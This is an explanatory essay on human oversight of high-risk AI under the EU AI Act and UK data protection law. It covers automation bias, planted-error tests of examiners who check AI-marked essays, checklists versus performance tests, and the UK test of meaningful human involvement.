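| Examiners accept wrong scores | Planted essays with known marks, and limits on workload | Managers retrain examiners or change the procedure | 14, 26 |
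| An update makes the marking harsher | Rescoring a fixed set of essays after every update | The board suspends the tool if marks have shifted | 12, 26, 72 |

If an examiner needs 10 minutes per essay, reading all 100,000 would take about 16,700 hours, and the tool would save little work. Reading a random sample of 5,000 would take about 830 hours. If the difference between the tool's mark and the examiner's has a standard deviation of 3 marks, the board would need about 565 essays from each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the tool marks one group half a mark more harshly. If, for example, 15 per cent of pupils wrote in a second language, the sample would include about 750 of their essays, which is enough.

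But no examiner would read the other 95,000 essays. The sample can reveal a pattern, but most pupils with a wrong mark would have to rely on the tool referring their essay to an examiner, or on an appeal. The board has to tell pupils that it uses the tool, which helps them decide whether to appeal. If they do appeal, Articles 9, 14 and 26 do not guarantee that a new examiner will mark the essay, so the board should provide for this in its own rules.

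### Why adding a person does not remove high-risk status

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a provider cannot avoid these duties by promising that an examiner will always make the final decision. The exam tool is high-risk even if it only recommends a mark. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a person's involvement does not change the purpose or area for which the provider intends the system, so it does not affect the classification.

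The Commission published the draft for comment and planned to adopt a final version, so organisations should check for one before relying on the draft's wording. Neither version would bind the courts. The Commission also planned separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, and these guidelines matter more for deciding what counts as effective oversight.

Human review can still affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, through an exception in Article 6(3). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that a provider can decide its system is not high-risk, even in a sensitive area, if the system poses no significant risk of harm. No authority has to approve that decision in advance. One of the exception's conditions covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review".

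A tool that checks examiners' finished marks for inconsistencies might fall outside the Act's high-risk class. But an examiner who sees that the tool disagrees may change a correct mark, just as doctors in Schlicker's heart-sound experiment abandoned correct first answers. The Act does not define proper review, and Article 14's duty on automation bias applies only to high-risk systems.

### The delay and the missing standards

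The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to the draft guidelines, the Act covers older systems only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

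One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, which translate the Act's general duties into detailed technical requirements. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others, including one on logging, transparency and human oversight, were still in development.

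The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the high-risk rules too demanding, and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment only delayed the rules without fixing them. The delay could be useful if researchers and standards bodies use it to work out how to test oversight, but it also makes pupils and job applicants wait another 16 months for the Act's protections.

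### The duty concerning automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They welcome the attention to psychology, but argue that the duty does not match the causes of the bias. Article 14 places the duty on the provider, which controls the system's interface and instructions, but overseers' reliance on the system also depends on their workload, training and working conditions, which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore interpret Article 26 as requiring deployers to deal with the causes they control. This interpretation is sensible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

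Awareness may also achieve little, since Wu's survey of developers suggests that knowing about a risk does not reliably make people more careful. A provider might try to comply by adding a warning to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue, however, that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a provider should have to show that its measures work. If a court agreed, a warning would not be enough to comply.

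Proving a violation would be difficult. An examiner who accepts one wrong score may have read the essay carefully and made the same mistake as the tool. To show automation bias, an investigator normally needs many decisions, preferably from an experiment that compares examiners with and without the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on experts who examine the working conditions and the logs. If the logs showed that an examiner approved 200 essays in 20 minutes, an expert could conclude that the examiner had not read them, even without knowing the right marks.

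Sometimes people also disagree about the right answer. In one of their examples, a provider defines a hiring result as unfair if any group's impact ratio, the measure used in New York City's bias audits, is below 0.8. An employer then invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interviews. The women's ratio is 0.75 (30% divided by 40%), which the provider counts as unfair, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer may reasonably judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law does not require it to use the provider's threshold. A court could not easily decide whether an overseer who accepted this result had made a mistake.

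The Act mentions the tendency to trust a system too much but not the tendency to trust it too little. A provider could reduce overtrust by making overseers more suspicious of every output, but they would then also reject more correct ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this drawback to protect human autonomy. But it would harm deployers and the people they make decisions about, so anyone testing oversight should count wrongly rejected outputs as well as missed errors.

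They propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research. That would be better than a fixed list of remedies, because plausible remedies, such as having overseers record their own judgement first, sometimes fail when researchers test them.

### Checklists and tests of whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. One is a checklist, which an auditor would use to ask whether the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This takes little effort, but an overseer could pass every item and still catch almost nothing. Anthropic's testers, for example, had a working way to reject commands but approved most of the dangerous ones.

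*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a checklist for employers. One question is whether overseers have adequate training to recognise the risks, which an employer could answer by pointing to a course without measuring what anyone learned. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) instead matches the Act's requirements to ways to verify them, including an assessment of whether operators can supervise the system and intervene. That is the right thing to assess, but the assessor still needs evidence of how operators perform.

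The alternative is to have overseers monitor the system for a set period and count the errors they catch. Langer and colleagues warn that this takes money and specialist knowledge, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the tests after updates or staff changes. They suggest combining the methods, for example by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result.

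But a checklist can give a clear but wrong result. Requiring a test whenever a provider or deployer relies on people to catch a serious error would be safer. The test need not take long. The exam board could plant 100 wrongly scored essays among the examiners' ordinary work, and marking those essays would take about 17 hours. If examiners caught 60 of them, their true hit rate would probably be between 50 and 70 per cent.

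A small business may not be able to afford even this, and Langer and colleagues worry that uncertainty about the rules could discourage small businesses from using AI. Providers could help by testing oversight with staff from several customers and publishing the results. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could defend whatever it did as the best possible. A regulator could prevent this by requiring organisations to set a target before testing.

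### Whether the Act bans systems that nobody can oversee

The Act has no explicit rule for cases where effective oversight is impossible, and the Dagstuhl template does not supply one. Article 14 comes close, because it requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. This implies that a system nobody can oversee does not comply.

If regulators applied that rule strictly, it could keep useful systems off the market. A sleeping patient cannot oversee an insulin pump, but automatic dose limits may make the pump safer than manual injections. Because Article 14 requires only measures that suit the risks and context, a regulator could accept those limits together with checks the patient makes while awake. The Act does not define "effectively", so it is unclear how far this flexibility extends.

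Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and VDE concludes that a provider may not put a system on the market otherwise. Article 9 therefore implies a ban on systems that neither people nor other safeguards can make safe enough.

That ban has two weaknesses. First, the provider, which wants to sell the system, judges whether the risk is acceptable. Second, Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Taken literally, it could leave out a risk that nobody can reduce, even though such a risk is the strongest reason not to sell a system. A regulator could answer that providers can nearly always reduce a risk by restricting what the system does or what it is for, so few risks would fall outside the article.

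An explicit rule would be better than relying on this argument. It could forbid the sale of a system for a particular use unless the provider shows that tested oversight, other safeguards or both reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This would put the burden of proof on those who propose the system, as Green wants.

### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain has no general AI law like the EU's, and its main rule on human review comes from data protection law. Since 5 February 2026, when an organisation makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, that person has had the right to get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Involving a person can therefore remove these safeguards in Britain, but it does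 not remove a system's high-risk status under the EU's Act.

Draft guidance from the Information Commission's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains the test (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). The reviewer must be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system and consider the relevant information. The review must take place in every case, before the decision affects the person, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

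The ICO lists awarding grades among the decisions that can be significant. If a British exam board had examiners check 5,000 of its 100,000 essays, the other 95,000 pupils would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the result. If examiners properly reviewed every essay, no pupil would have these two rights, which is reasonable. But a board whose examiners clicked through every score might also claim that they were involved, and a pupil would struggle to prove otherwise. In a draft impact assessment in May, the ICO reported evidence that organisations apply the test inconsistently. In November it still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

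EU data protection law also restricts solely automated decisions. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's highest court treated a credit score as an automated decision where the lender's final choice depended decisively on the score, even if an employee had the power to decide otherwise. This makes it harder to avoid safeguards by having a person sign off on the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

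The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation in September. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises AI developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The committee also says that the "mere presence" of a person does not make human involvement meaningful. It wants a ban on some uses of AI, prior approval for other high-risk systems and a single oversight body.

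Prior approval would address a weakness in the EU's Act by having someone other than the provider judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But the approving body would need its own evidence, which Australia's Ombudsman lacked when he examined Robodebt.

Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, agrees with the committee that a reviewer must be informed and independent, and adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, also stresses that the people affected must be able to learn that AI was involved and challenge the result. The British rule gives them specific rights to do so only when human involvement is missing, although they may need those rights just as much when a reviewer has followed bad advice.

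Existing public law might fill part of this gap. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) relies on the *Tameside* case, in which the judges held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the information a decision requires. A minister had ordered a council to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils for those schools in time, but had not found out whether it could do so without the teachers' cooperation.

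Huq argues that an authority that relies heavily on an AI recommendation should investigate whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. An official could not meet that duty just by reading the file and signing. But a court would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have considered the inquiries sufficient, and the duty would not help someone turned down by a private employer or lender.
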